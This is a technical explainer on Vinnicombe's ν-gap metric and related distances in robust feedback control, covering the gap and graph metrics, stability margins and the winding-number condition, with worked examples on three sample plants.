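# The ν-gap metric and other distances that judge a model by the controllers it yields

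## Why a good fit to data does not make a good model for control

The ν-gap metric measures the distance between two dynamical systems, such as an aircraft and the equations an engineer uses to describe it. It ranges from 0 to 1, and when it is small, any controller that stabilises one system with enough margin also stabilises the other. Vinnicombe, a control theorist at Cambridge, introduced it in the early 1990s. It belongs to a family of distances that control theorists have developed since about 1980, because how closely a model's output matches the real system's measured output is a poor guide to whether the model yields a good controller.

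Engineers call the real system the plant. They can set its input, such as fuel flow, and measure its output, such as power. A controller is a rule that computes the input, and in a feedback loop it does so from the measured output. Testing controllers on the plant is slow and sometimes dangerous, so engineers design them on a model and then move them to the plant. Each controller therefore has a designed loop, in which it runs on the model, and an achieved loop, in which it runs on the plant.

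Gevers (2005) writes in *Identification for Control* that engineers mostly kept modelling and control design apart from 1965 to the late 1980s. They fitted the best model they could, then designed the controller as if the model were the true system. This would be harmless if the model were exact, but engineers rarely have an exact model and often do not want one, because a controller designed from a model is about as complicated as the model. Simple models can give very good control if they get a few features of the plant right, but it is hard to know which features those are.

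### Transfer functions and feedback loops

A linear plant obeys a linear differential equation, and its transfer function is a compact way of writing that equation. The plant dy/dt = −y + u, with input u and output y, has the transfer function 1/(s+1), where s stands for differentiation. Replacing s with jω, where j is the square root of −1, gives one complex number for each frequency ω. Its magnitude is the gain, the factor by which the plant scales a sine wave of that frequency, and its angle is the phase shift. The complex numbers for all frequencies make up the frequency response.

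The poles are the values of s at which the denominator is zero. A pole at p adds a term e^(pt) to the response, so a plant is stable if all its poles have negative real parts.

Now close a loop. Let r be the output the engineer wants and d a disturbance that adds to the plant's output. The controller C sets u = C(r − y), the plant P gives y = Pu + d, and solving for y yields

y = [PC/(1+PC)] r + [1/(1+PC)] d.

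The factor S = 1/(1+PC) is the sensitivity function. The loop suppresses disturbances at frequencies where PC is large, since S is small there, and amplifies them where PC is close to −1, since S is then large. Differentiating PC/(1+PC) with respect to P shows that a small relative error in P causes a relative error in the closed loop S times as large. With PC = 100, a 10 percent error in P causes an error of only about 0.1 percent in the closed loop. Feedback thus reduces the effect of modelling errors at some frequencies and can magnify it at others, depending on the controller.

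A feedback loop can be unstable even when its output responds stably to the reference. The course notes *Robustness analysis for unstructured uncertainty* give an example with the plant (s−1)/(s+1) and the controller k(s+1)/(s(s−1)). The factors s−1 cancel in the product, and the transfer function from the reference to the output is k/(s+k), which is stable for positive k. But the transfer function from the reference to the plant's input has a pole at +1, so the input grows without limit. Control theorists therefore require every transfer function around the loop to be stable.

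Control engineers often use the H-infinity norm, the peak gain over all frequencies, to reduce a frequency response to one number. For a plant with one input and one output, it is the highest point of the Bode magnitude plot, the graph of gain against frequency (Guerrero, Sandberg and Rojas, 2026, *Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric*). An unstable system has infinite norm by convention. The norm of the difference between plant and model can rank models in the wrong order for control, even though it looks like a natural distance between the two.

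### A poor model that serves well

Gevers gives a small example, inspired by an earlier one of Skelton's, in which the plant is 1/(s+1) and the model is 1/s. The model describes the plant very poorly. With a constant input of 1, the plant's output levels off at 1, while the model's output grows without bound. At zero frequency the plant has a gain of 1 and the model has infinite gain, so the H-infinity norm of their difference is infinite.

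Suppose the plant and the model are each connected to a controller that multiplies the error r − y by a constant K. The closed loops are K/(s+1+K) for the plant and K/(s+K) for the model. Their difference is K/((s+K)(s+K+1)), which is largest at zero frequency, where it equals 1/(K+1). With K = 100, after a unit step in r, the plant's loop settles at 0.990 with a time constant of 9.9 milliseconds and the model's settles at 1 with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, so the two loops are the same for most purposes.

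With K = 1 the plant settles at 0.5, while the model still predicts 1. With K = 0.1 the plant reaches only 0.09. The mismatch between plant and model is the same in all these cases. Gevers concludes that whether a model is fit for control design depends as much on the controller as on the mismatch.

### Three plants, with and without feedback

Good fits can mislead just as badly. Take three plants:

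P1 = 100/(2s+1), P2 = 100/(2s−1), P3 = 100/(s+1)².

P1 has a pole at −1/2, P3 has two at −1, and P2 has one at +1/2, which makes it unstable. Without a controller, a unit step at the input produces these outputs:

| Plant | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 4 s | After 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 39 | 63 | 86 | 99 |
| P3 | 26 | 59 | 91 | 100 |
| P2 | 65 | 172 | 639 | 14,741 |

P1 and P3 both rise to 100 and are never more than 14 apart, so anyone choosing a model of P1 from this table would pick P3 over P2. The H-infinity norm leads to the same choice, because the difference P1 − P3 has a peak gain of 22.7, compared with 100 for each plant, while the norm of P1 − P2 is infinite.

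Under unit feedback, C = 1, the loops become

- P1: 100/(2s+101)
- P2: 100/(2s+99)
- P3: 100/(s²+2s+101)

The closed loops around P1 and P2 are nearly identical. They settle at 0.990 and 1.010, with time constants of 19.8 and 20.2 milliseconds, and their step responses never differ by more than about 0.02. The feedback has moved P2's unstable pole from +0.5 to −49.5, close to P1's closed-loop pole at −50.5. The loop around P3 has a damping ratio of about 0.1, so it rings. Its output overshoots to 1.71 after a third of a second and oscillates with a period of 0.63 seconds. It takes about 4 seconds to settle, while the other two take less than a tenth of a second. Its sensitivity function peaks at 5.1, so the loop amplifies disturbances near 10 radians per second about five times.

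The ringing comes from phase lag. A lag of 180 degrees turns negative feedback into positive feedback, and if the gain round the loop is 1 at that frequency, an oscillation sustains itself. A textbook chapter from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a plant with three equal lags, a/(s+1)³. At √3 radians per second each lag contributes 60 degrees and the gain is a/8, so the loop is on the border of instability when a = 8. P3 has only two lags and never quite reaches 180 degrees, so it stays stable at any gain. But at the frequency where its gain falls to 1, it is only 11.5 degrees short. P1 and P2 differ greatly at low frequencies but hardly at all at 50 radians per second, where their gain falls to 1 and the loop is sensitive to small differences. Their phases there are −89.4 and −90.6 degrees.

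An engineer could still tell P1 from P3 by looking closely at clean data. *When are two systems similar?*, a page in the documentation of the control software library JuliaControl, gives a pair that is harder to tell apart, taken from Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems*. The plants are 100/(s+1) and 100/((s+1)(0.025s+1)²), which adds two very fast lags. The norm of their difference is 4.84, under 5 percent of the peak gain, and with a little measurement noise it would be very hard to say which plant had produced a given step response. Yet under unit feedback, the closed loop is stable with the first plant and unstable with the second.

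A step experiment hides such differences because a step puts most of its energy into low frequencies. Models are usually fitted by minimising the average squared prediction error over the data, and an error at a given frequency affects that average only to the extent that the input contains that frequency. A step has a hundredth of the power at 10 radians per second that it has at 1, so the part of the plant that determines whether the loop oscillates hardly affects a least-squares fit.

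Control of plants with several inputs and outputs can also fail in another way. In *Robust Control, H∞, ν and Glover-McFarlane*, a set of lecture slides from Lund University, Bernharsson and Åström show a distillation column with two valves, whose gain in one input direction is 142 times its gain in the other. The controller inverts the model, and the designed loop responds smoothly, with neither output disturbing the other. But when one valve delivers 20 percent more than commanded and the other 20 percent less, which is perhaps an ordinary error for industrial valves, the achieved loop overshoots by 500 percent. The loop remains stable, so a test of stability alone would not reveal the problem.

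### What a distance for control has to do

Any useful distance must be able to put a stable and an unstable plant close together, since P1 and P2 are interchangeable under unit feedback. Older descriptions of model error do not allow this. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, if the true plant is the model plus a stable error of bounded size, then every plant in the resulting set has exactly the model's unstable poles. The engineer must therefore know those poles before starting, yet a tiny change in a plant can decide whether a pole is unstable. MathWorks' *gapmetric*, a documentation page for the MATLAB function that computes these distances, compares the unstable plant 1/(s−0.001) with the stable plant 1/(s+0.001). Unit feedback turns them into the nearly identical 1/(s+0.999) and 1/(s+1.001).

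Measuring the error relative to the model does not help. *Robustness analysis for unstructured uncertainty* gives the standard test, which multiplies the relative error by the designed loop PC/(1+PC). If the product's magnitude stays below 1 at all frequencies, the achieved loop is stable. With P1 as the model and C = 1, the relative error of P3 is −s²/(s+1)² and the product peaks at 0.96, so P3 narrowly passes, although its closed loop, while stable, rings. The relative error of P2 is 2/(2s−1), which is unstable, so the test does not apply, even though P2 behaves just like the model in closed loop.

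A distance also has to weight each frequency by the effect of feedback there, because the closed-loop difference is the open-loop difference multiplied by both sensitivity functions. At zero frequency P1 and P2 have the values 100 and −100, but feedback shrinks this difference of 200 to a harmless 0.02. At 10 radians per second P1 and P3 differ by only 4.9, but the closed loops still differ by 4.9, which ruins the design. The ν-gap ranks the pairs correctly, at about 0.02 between P1 and P2 and 0.90 between P1 and P3.

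How far one fixed weighting can serve every control problem is disputed. Christen's *Is the ν-Gap Metric Useful for Industrial Applications?*, from Ford's research centre in Aachen, argues that in practice the engineer has to add frequency weights that express the control objective, and that the resulting distance holds only for those weights. The three plants lend this objection some support. Reducing the controller's gain from 1 to 0.01 gives the loops 1/(2s+2) for P1, 1/(s²+2s+2) for P3 and 1/(2s) for P2. P1 and P3 both settle at 0.5, P3 with a slight overshoot, while P2 grows without limit, so for this controller the good fit was the right guide.

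So the distance must come with a guarantee for a specified set of controllers. The engineer who chooses a model does not yet have a controller, because its design will depend on the model. One approach is to include a controller in the criterion and revise model and controller in turn. The gap metrics instead give a guarantee for a whole class of controllers at once. Guerrero and colleagues state it for the ν-gap. Every controller has a stability margin on the model, a number between 0 and 1, and if the ν-gap between model and plant is at most β, every controller whose margin exceeds β stabilises the plant.

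The gain of 0.01 falls just outside this guarantee. Its margin on P1 is 200/10001, or about 0.02, which equals the ν-gap between P1 and P2. With this gain, P2 is exactly on the edge of instability.

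## The gap and graph metrics, 1980 to 1990

One could drop the convention that unstable systems have infinite norm and measure the distance between P1 and P2 by the peak of |P1(jω) − P2(jω)| over all frequencies, which is 200. Young (1998), in *Some Function-Theoretic Issues in Feedback Stabilisation*, notes that this has a physical basis, since two plants are then close if they produce similar outputs from the same input. But a small distance does not guarantee that a controller that stabilises one plant will stabilise the other. The plants 1/(s+1) and 1/(s+1) + ε/(s−1) differ by at most ε at every frequency, yet any controller that stabilises 1/(s+1) fails to stabilise the other plant once ε is small enough, because the pole at +1 remains and the input has less effect on it as ε shrinks.

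One way around this is to compare only plants with the same number of unstable poles. An exact formula then gives the largest neighbourhood of a model that one controller can stabilise. Young objects that the restriction comes from the method of solution and has no engineering justification. The plant or its model may also have a pole exactly on the imaginary axis, which makes even the peak infinite.

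### Comparing graphs

In *Unstable Systems and Feedback* (1981), a paper given at a 1980 conference, Zames and El-Sakkary compared the systems' graphs instead. A system's graph is the set of all pairs (u, y) of finite-energy signals in which y is the output that the input u produces from rest. The energy of a signal is the integral of its square.

If the plant is stable, every finite-energy input belongs to some pair in the graph. An unstable plant has fewer. P2 = 100/(2s−1) obeys dy/dt = y/2 + 50u, so its output is

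y(t) = 50 e^(t/2) ∫₀ᵗ e^(−τ/2) u(τ) dτ.

This has finite energy only if the integral tends to zero as t grows, so any input in one direction must later be offset by input in the other. A stabilising controller produces such inputs. In a stable loop, all signals have finite energy as long as the external disturbances do, so the plant's input and output form a pair in its graph. Inputs that would give P2 an output with infinite energy never occur, so a comparison of plants for use in feedback can leave them out.

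Sums and multiples of pairs in a graph are also in the graph, so it is a subspace, like a line or plane through the origin but with infinitely many dimensions. Its orthogonal projection Π takes any pair of finite-energy signals to the nearest pair in the graph. The gap between two systems is

δ(P1, P2) = ‖Π1 − Π2‖,

where the norm is the largest factor by which the operator can magnify a pair. Mathematicians already used this distance to study when operators have inverses, as Georgiou and Smith (2008), in *Feedback Control and the Arrow of Time*, recall.

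If an amplifier has constant gain k, its input and output (u, y) always lie on the line through the origin with slope k. For two amplifiers whose lines are at an angle θ to each other, the difference of the projection matrices onto the lines has eigenvalues sin θ and −sin θ, so the gap is sin θ. Gains of 1 and 2 correspond to lines at 45 and 63.4 degrees, which gives a gap of 0.32. Gains of 100 and −100, which are the gains of P1 and P2 at zero frequency, correspond to two nearly vertical lines only 1.1 degrees apart, which gives a gap of 0.02.

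The gap depends on the units. Recording the output in hundredths of a volt changes the gains of the amplifiers from 1 and 2 to 100 and 200, which are only 0.005 apart. MathWorks therefore tells users to multiply the plant by weighting functions before using the gap in a design.

For dynamic systems, the angle varies from one pair of signals to another, and the gap measures the worst case. De Does (1995), in *State-space formulas for the computation of the gap*, defines the directed gap from P1 to P2 as the largest distance to the graph of P2 from any pair of signals with total energy 1 in the graph of P1. The gap is the larger of the two directed gaps. Sasane (2010), in *The New ν-Metric Induces the Classical Gap Topology*, notes that the directed gaps are equal whenever the gap is below 1.

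### Normalised coprime factors and Georgiou's formula

To compute a gap one needs a convenient description of the graph, and normalised coprime factors provide it. Take the first-order plant P = k/(s−a), with k positive, which is unstable if a is positive. Divide its numerator and denominator by s+c, with c positive:

N = k/(s+c), M = (s−a)/(s+c).

Both factors are stable, and N/M = P whatever c is. On the imaginary axis

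|N|² + |M|² = (k² + a² + ω²)/(c² + ω²),

which equals 1 at every frequency if c = √(a² + k²). That choice normalises the factors. They are coprime if there are stable X and Y with XN + YM = 1, which rules out a common unstable zero. Here X = (a+c)/k and Y = 1 will do.

The graph of P is then the set of pairs (Mq, Nq) for every finite-energy signal q, and normalisation gives each pair the same energy as its q. For P2, M is zero at s = 1/2, which is another form of the condition on the integral.

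P1 has k = 50 and a = −0.5, and P2 has k = 50 and a = 0.5, so c = 50.0025 for both. Their factors are

- P1: N = 50/(s+50.0025), M = (s+0.5)/(s+50.0025)
- P2: N = 50/(s+50.0025), M = (s−0.5)/(s+50.0025)

Moving the pole across the imaginary axis leaves N as it was and changes M by 1/(s+50.0025), whose peak gain is 0.02.

Early users of the gap often had to make do with estimates. El-Sakkary, in *The Gap Metric*, supplied upper bounds for cases that the exact formulas did not cover. In 1988 Georgiou gave a general formula. Stack the two factors in a column G = (M, N). Then

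δ(P1, P2) = max { inf ‖G1 − G2Q‖, inf ‖G2 − G1Q‖ },

where each infimum is over all stable Q and the norm is the H-infinity norm. The signal q generates the pair G1q in the graph of P1, and Qq generates the pair G2Qq in the graph of P2. The norm is therefore the worst error when pairs from the graph of P2 imitate pairs from the graph of P1. The commutant lifting theorem, a result in operator theory, guarantees that restricting the imitation to a single stable filter Q does not increase this worst error.

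For P1 and P2, choosing Q = 1 gives an error of 1/50.0025 in both directions, so their gap is at most 0.019999.

### The stability margin and what it guarantees

To collect the transfer functions around the loop in one matrix, let u0 be a disturbance added at the plant's input and y0 the reference, so that u = u0 + C(y0 − y) and y = Pu. Solving for u and y gives (u, y) = T(P,C)(u0, y0), with

T(P,C) = 1/(1+PC) × [ 1, C ; P, PC ],

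where the semicolon separates the rows. The loop is stable if all four entries are stable. The stability margin is then

b(P,C) = 1/‖T(P,C)‖,

and it is zero if the loop is unstable. A loop with a small margin strongly amplifies some combination of disturbance and reference.

Young points out that T is a projection. It splits the outside signals (u0, y0) into the pair (u, y), which lies in the plant's graph, and a remainder that lies in the controller's graph. The loop is stable exactly when every pair of signals splits this way, and b is the sine of the smallest angle between the two graphs. This suggests that the loop stays stable if the plant's graph rotates by less than that angle, and Georgiou and Smith (1990) proved it in *Optimal robustness in the gap metric*. They showed that C stabilises every plant within gap β of P if and only if β is less than b(P,C).

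The proof that a margin above β is enough takes three steps.

1. Suppose P′ is within gap β of P. By Georgiou's formula there is a stable Q that brings G′Q within β of G (or as near to that as one likes). Write G′Q = G + Δ. Since Q cancels in the ratio, P′ = (N + ΔN)/(M + ΔM), where the errors ΔM and ΔN are stable and have combined size at most β.
2. Write the controller as C = U/V, also with normalised coprime factors. The loop around P is stable exactly when D = VM + UN has a stable inverse. Because all the factors have unit combined size, ‖T‖ = ‖1/D‖, so 1/D has norm 1/b.
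3. For P′ the corresponding quantity, multiplied by Q, is D(1 + X), where X = (VΔM + UΔN)/D. X is stable and its norm is at most β/b, which is below 1. The series 1 − X + X² − … therefore converges to a stable inverse of 1 + X, so C stabilises P′.

Conversely, if β is b or more, one can choose errors of size b that make 1 + X zero at the frequency where T is largest, so some plant within the gap has an unstable loop.

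P1 and P2 come very close to this limit. A gain of 0.01 leaves P2 on the edge of instability but has margin 0.019998 on P1, so by the theorem the gap between P1 and P2 is at least 0.019998. Together with the upper bound from Q = 1, this gives a gap of 0.0200.

The theorem also bounds the loss of margin. The arcsine of b(P′,C) is at least the arcsine of b(P,C) minus the arcsine of δ(P,P′). In an example from MathWorks, the controller 4.4/s has margin 0.196 on the plant (s+2)/(s²+5s+10), and the gap between that plant and (s+1)/(s²+3s+10) is 0.139. The bound guarantees a margin of at least 0.058 on the second plant, and the actual margin is about 0.100. If the controller changes as well, the arcsine of the gap between the old and new controllers is also subtracted. This matters when an engineer replaces a complicated controller with a simpler one.

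### The controller with the largest margin

A designer who knows only that the plant is near the model would want the controller with the largest b. Glover and McFarlane had already solved an equivalent problem at the end of the 1980s. They looked for the controller that tolerates the largest stable errors in the normalised coprime factors, and Georgiou and Smith's 1990 paper showed that the same controller tolerates the largest gap. The largest margin is

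b_opt = √(1 − ‖G‖_H²).

The Hankel norm ‖G‖_H measures how much past inputs to G can affect its future output. If an input of unit energy is applied to G up to time zero and then switched off, the norm is the square root of the largest energy that can still come out. It can be computed from two standard matrix equations, so an engineer can find the best achievable margin before designing a controller.

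For the first-order plant k/(s−a) the result is short:

b_opt = √((1 − a/c)/2).

The constant gain (a+c)/k achieves b_opt, and the four-entry matrix then has the same size at every frequency. The best gains are 0.99 for P1 and 1.01 for P2, with margins of 0.711 and 0.704. Unit feedback is nearly as good, with margins of 0.707 and 0.700. With k = 0.1 and a = 1, the plant has a fast instability and a weak input. b_opt falls to 0.05, so no controller can tolerate a modelling error of more than 0.05 in the gap.

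In a 2008 paper, Georgiou and Smith apply the same measure to a simple model of a bicycle, with the steering angle as input and the tilt as output. A bicycle steered by its front wheel has a positive b_opt at every forward speed they plot. With rear-wheel steering, b_opt is lower at every speed and drops to zero at 1.5 metres per second. At that speed an unstable pole and a zero of the transfer function coincide, so no controller can stabilise the model.

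A controller may work on two plants even when the gap between them is large. The gap between P1 and P3 = 100/(s+1)² is 0.90, and unit feedback has a margin of only 0.0995 on P3. But the best controller for P3, (2.0954s + 10.8184)/(s + 23.2649), works on all three plants, with a margin of 0.43 on P3 and P1 and 0.41 on P2, even though a gap of 0.90 is too large to guarantee this.

### The graph metric and the weakest topology

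Vidyasagar (1984) proposed a closely related distance in *The graph metric for unstable plants and robustness estimates for feedback stability*, before Georgiou's formula appeared. In today's notation it is the same formula with the added condition that Q have norm at most 1. This leaves fewer filters Q to choose from, so the graph metric is at least as large as the gap. It is also at most twice the gap, because if Q achieves an error δ, its norm is at most 1+δ, and dividing Q by 1+δ meets the condition while adding at most δ to the error.

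A sequence of plants therefore converges in the gap if and only if it converges in the graph metric. This means that the two distances define the same topology, which determines which sequences converge and to what. Vidyasagar showed that this topology, called the graph topology, is the weakest in which feedback stability is robust.

Robust here means that if the plants Pn converge to P and C stabilises P, then C stabilises Pn from some n onwards. For performance to be robust as well, T(Pn,C) must converge to T(P,C). A distance that puts any two different plants 1 apart has both properties, because a sequence converges only if it eventually stops changing, but it is useless to an engineer whose model is never exact. The weakest topology with both properties lets the most sequences converge. In the gap, Pn converges to P exactly when the closed loops converge under a controller that stabilises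 P, so no distance with both properties can let more sequences converge.

The plants 1/(s − 1/n), for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, converge to 1/s in the gap, even though each is unstable and its difference from 1/s has infinite norm. They converge because their normalised factors approach those of 1/s, with an error of about 1/n. Under unit feedback the loops are 1/(s + 1 − 1/n), which approach 1/(s+1). By contrast, the plants 1/(s+1) + ε/(s−1) do not converge to 1/(s+1) as ε shrinks. The best controller for 1/(s+1), a gain of 0.414, has margin 0.92 but does not stabilise any of these plants with ε below 3.4, so their gap from 1/(s+1) is at least 0.92.

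In *Linear feedback systems and the graph topology*, Cantoni and Vinnicombe (2002) later extended the result to general linear systems, including time-varying ones, without using coprime factors. They also showed that the difference between two closed loops with the same controller lies between two multiples of the gap between the plants. Under unit feedback, T changes by 0.04 in norm between P1 and P2, which is twice their gap, and by 9.8 between P1 and P3. The multiple in the upper bound has to grow as the margins shrink, and unit feedback has a very small margin on P3.

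### What the gap left unsettled

The topology determines which plants count as close in the limit, but many distances share the same topology, and an engineer with one model needs a number. The gap provides one, but it cannot be read off a plot of the frequency responses, because Q has to be stable and so its value at each frequency depends on its values at all the others. Computing the gap therefore requires an optimisation over all frequencies together, and the result does not show where the model needs improvement. De Does found a method that avoids the factorisation, but on random third-order systems it reduced the arithmetic by only about a fifth.

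The gap can also be larger than the guarantee requires. The plants (s−1)/(s+1) and (2s−1)/(s+1) have a gap of 1/3, so the theorem covers controllers with margins above 1/3 on the first plant. But every controller with a margin above 1/√10, about 0.316, also stabilises the second plant. This bound is the lowest possible, because the constant gain −1/2 has a margin of exactly 1/√10 and does not stabilise the second plant. The excess is often tiny. For 50/(s+50) and the same plant with an added lag 8/(s+8), MathWorks computes a gap of 0.6148, where 0.6147 would be enough.

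Allowing Q to be any bounded function of frequency, stable or not, would remove both weaknesses for this pair. The formula could then be calculated separately at each frequency, and the largest value would be 0.316. But the same change would make 1/(s+1) and 1/(s+1) + ε/(s−1) close again and remove the stability guarantee. Vinnicombe's ν-gap keeps the frequency-by-frequency calculation and adds a test that excludes such pairs.

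## Vinnicombe's ν-gap, 1991 to 2001

Vinnicombe (1993), in *Frequency domain uncertainty and the graph topology*, defined the ν-gap between two plants as the largest separation between their frequency responses over all frequencies, provided the plants pass a test that counts the roots of a polynomial. If they fail the test, the ν-gap is 1. A formula gives the separation at each frequency as a number between 0 and 1.

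### The chordal distance

At a single frequency each plant is just a complex number. The separation between two such numbers, p1 and p2, is their chordal distance

κ(p1, p2) = |p1 − p2| / √((1 + |p1|²)(1 + |p2|²)).

Sala (2022) shows in *ν-gap metric* that the ν-gap between two constant-gain amplifiers is the sine of the angle between their lines of output against input. This is also their distance in the gap metric.

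Complex numbers need one more dimension, so their images lie on a sphere of diameter 1 that touches the complex plane at zero. A straight line from the top of the sphere to the number p crosses the surface at one other point, which is the image of p on this Riemann sphere. The chordal distance between two numbers is the length of the straight chord between their images. Zero is at the bottom, numbers of magnitude 1 lie on the equator, and very large numbers lie close together near the top, whatever their phase. The top itself represents infinity, so the distance is still defined for a plant with a pole on the imaginary axis, such as 1/s. The largest possible distance is 1, between points at opposite ends of a diameter, such as the images of 1 and −1 or of zero and infinity.

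A small relative error ε in a number p moves its image by about ε|p|/(1+|p|²), which is largest when |p| is 1. A 10 percent error moves it by 0.05 at a gain of 1, but only by 0.001 at a gain of 100 or 0.01. Feedback with a controller gain of about 1 is also most sensitive to error where the plant's gain is near 1, because PC can come close to −1 only there. A plant within 0.2 of a model whose response is 1 must have a gain between 0.66 and 1.51 and a phase within 23 degrees of the model's.

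### The winding-number condition

The chordal distance alone does not show whether a controller that stabilises the model will also stabilise the plant. For example, if the model is the constant gain 1, the integrator 1/s and the reversed integrator −1/s are both at chordal distance 1/√2, or about 0.71, from it at every frequency. But a controller with a positive gain C gives 1/s a stable closed-loop pole at −C and −1/s an unstable one at +C. Young shows that every stable plant has unstable plants within any chosen chordal distance of it at all frequencies, however small that distance is. A controller gain of zero stabilises the stable plant but not the unstable ones.

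Georgiou and Smith attribute the problem to the direction of time. The equation dy/dt = y + u has the transfer function 1/(s−1). Its solutions grow when solved forwards from rest and stay bounded when solved backwards in time, but the frequency response is the same in both cases. Comparing frequency responses alone therefore doesn't distinguish stable from unstable systems, and the winding-number condition restores that distinction.

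To apply the condition, form the function

f(s) = 1 + P2(−s)P1(s).

The plants pass if f is nonzero at every frequency and the winding number of f, plus the number of unstable poles of P1, equals the number of unstable poles of P2. Poles on the imaginary axis count as unstable for P2 but not for P1. The winding number is how many times f(s) circles the origin as s travels once round the boundary of the right half-plane. It equals the number of zeros of f in the right half-plane minus the number of poles there.

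For P1 = 100/(2s+1) and P2 = 100/(2s−1), one can check this by hand. P2(−s) is −100/(2s+1), so

f(s) = 1 − 10,000/(2s+1)² = (2s−99)(2s+101)/(2s+1)².

This function has one zero in the right half-plane, at 49.5, and no poles there, so its winding number is 1. P2 has one unstable pole and P1 has none, so the difference is also 1 and the plants satisfy the winding number condition.

Georgiou and Smith also give an equivalent test that needs only one polynomial. Write the plants as n1/d1 and n2/d2 and form

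h(s) = d1(s)d2(−s) + n1(s)n2(−s).

The plants pass if h has no roots on the imaginary axis and has as many roots in the right half-plane as P2 has poles in total. For the model 1 and the plant 1/s, h is 1 − s, whose root is at +1, so they pass and their ν-gap is 0.71. For 1 and −1/s, the root is at −1, so they fail and their ν-gap is 1. For 1 and 1/s², h is s² + 1, whose roots are both on the imaginary axis, so this pair also fails. At 1 radian per second the response of 1/s² is −1, directly opposite 1 on the sphere, so the ν-gap is again 1.

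The plants 1/(s+1) and 1/(s+1) + ε/(s−1), which defeated the simpler distances, give

h(s) = s³ + s² − (2+ε)s − (2−ε).

When ε is small, the roots are near −1, −1.41 and 1.41. Only one is in the right half-plane, but the second plant has two poles, so the plants fail the winding-number condition. Their ν-gap is therefore 1, even though the chordal distance between them never exceeds ε.

As ε grows, a second root crosses into the right half-plane at ε = 2, after which the plants pass the test. The ν-gap does not jump there, because at ε = 2 the plants have gains of 1 and −1 at zero frequency, so their chordal distance is already 1. In general, the ν-gap never jumps when the test result changes, because the winding number can change only when f passes through zero, where κ equals 1. As Guerrero and colleagues explain, if two plants are close in chordal distance but fail the test, any continuous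 change from one to the other passes through a plant at distance 1 from the first.

The converse does not always hold. Brinsmead (2002) reports that for plants with several inputs and outputs, the condition is equivalent to the existence of a continuous path of a particular kind. But some pairs of plants with a single input and output satisfy the condition even though no continuous path of such plants joins them. Sala tells engineers that the condition is neither intuitive nor very important in practice, though the mathematics is wrong without it.

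### Why the ν-gap is never larger than the gap

The ν-gap has a formula of the same form as Georgiou's formula for the gap, with G again the column of a plant's normalised coprime factors:

δν(P1, P2) = inf ‖G1 − G2Q‖,

but Q no longer has to be stable. It now ranges over all bounded functions of frequency that have a bounded inverse and winding number zero.

One can therefore find the best Q separately at each frequency, where G1 and G2 are vectors of length 1. The multiple of G2 nearest to G1 is the projection of G1 onto G2, which leaves an error of |M2N1 − N2M1|. Normalisation makes |M|² equal to 1/(1+|P|²), so this error equals κ(P1, P2). The projection corresponds to Q = M2(−s)M1(s) + N2(−s)N1(s), whose winding number is zero exactly when the plants pass the test.

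If the gap is below 1, any stable Q that comes close to achieving it also has a stable inverse. Such a Q has no poles or zeros in the right half-plane, so its winding number is zero and the formula for the ν-gap allows it too. The ν-gap is therefore minimized over all of these Q and many others, so it cannot be larger than the gap. For (s−1)/(s+1) and (2s−1)/(s+1), the gap is 1/3 and the ν-gap is 0.316. The gap is also at most the ν-gap divided by b_opt(P1), the largest stability margin any controller achieves on P1, so the two distances define the same topology.

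If Q need not be stable, the errors in the coprime factors may be unstable too, and the series argument that proved the gap theorem no longer applies as it stands. The small-gain theorem guarantees stability when the gain round a loop is below 1. Lanzon and Papageorgiou (2009) credit Glover with getting round the problem by noticing that this theorem still holds for unstable errors if a condition on the number of poles and zeros is met. Glover used this only for errors added to the plant, and Vinnicombe applied the idea to the ν-gap.

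### What the ν-gap guarantees

Vinnicombe's main theorem is an equivalence. For any β below b_opt(P1),

every controller C with b(P1,C) > β stabilises P2 if and only if δν(P1,P2) ≤ β.

β is restricted because no controller has a margin above b_opt(P1), so for any larger β the first statement is true of every P2.

The sphere shows why the "if" half holds. A loop is on the border of instability when 1 + PC is zero at some frequency, which happens when P(jω) equals −1/C(jω). So at each frequency the controller marks one point on the sphere that the plant must avoid. Gevers, Bombois and colleagues, in *The Role of Experimental Conditions in Model Validation for Control*, write the stability margin in these terms: for a stable loop,

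b(P,C) = min over ω of κ(P(jω), −1/C(jω)).

The margin is thus the smallest distance between P1 and the forbidden point over all frequencies, and the ν-gap is the largest distance between P1 and P2. If the margin is larger than the ν-gap, P2 cannot reach the forbidden point at any frequency. The winding-number condition then ensures that the loop around P2, like the loop around P1, has no unstable poles.

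The "only if" half means, in the words of Griggs, Lanzon and Anderson (2004), that a plant too far from the nominal one "will be destabilized by some controller" with the specified margin. One such controller has a forbidden point equal to the second plant's response at the frequency where the two plants are farthest apart. For (s−1)/(s+1) and (2s−1)/(s+1), the largest separation is at infinite frequency, where the responses are 1 and 2. The gain −1/2 has its forbidden point at 2, and its margin on the first plant equals the ν-gap, 0.316. For P1 and P2, the largest separation is at zero frequency, where P2's response is −100, which is the forbidden point of the gain 0.01.

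It follows that no distance with the same guarantee can be smaller than the ν-gap. Suppose another distance d has this guarantee and d(P1,P2) = β for some β below b_opt(P1). Then every controller with margin above β stabilises P2, so the ν-gap is at most β by the "only if" half. The gap metric has the "if" half but not the "only if" half, which is why it can be larger than necessary.

The second theorem is the gap's bound on the loss of margin, now with the ν-gap in it:

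arcsin b(P2,C) ≥ arcsin b(P1,C) − arcsin δν(P1,P2).

The arcsines are distances along the surface of the sphere, since two points joined by a straight chord of length κ are arcsin κ apart along the surface. The theorem is the triangle inequality for these distances. If P1 is at least a certain distance from the forbidden point and P2 is close to P1, then P2 cannot be much nearer to the forbidden point. Young notes that the bound is sharp, so an engineer who knows only the margin and the ν-gap cannot guarantee more than the theorem does.

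Both theorems compare the smallest value of one quantity with the largest value of another, and these may occur at quite different frequencies. Gevers and colleagues therefore prefer another of Vinnicombe's results, which makes the comparison at each frequency. If the ν-gap is below 1, C stabilises P1, and

κ(P1(jω), P2(jω)) < κ(P1(jω), −1/C(jω)) at every ω,

then C also stabilises P2. Take 1/(s+1) as the model, 1/s as the plant and a controller gain of 2. The ν-gap is 0.71 and the margin only 0.45, so the main theorem gives no guarantee. But the plants are 0.71 apart only at zero frequency, where the model is 0.95 from the forbidden point. The margin falls to 0.45 only at high frequencies, where the plants are almost identical. The test passes at every frequency, and the loop around 1/s is indeed stable, with its pole at −2.

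### The three plants again

For P1 and P2 the formula simplifies to

κ = 200/(10,001 + 4ω²).

The separation is largest at zero frequency, so the ν-gap is its value there, 200/10,001, or 0.0200. At 50 radians per second, where both gains fall to 1, the separation is half that, 0.01.

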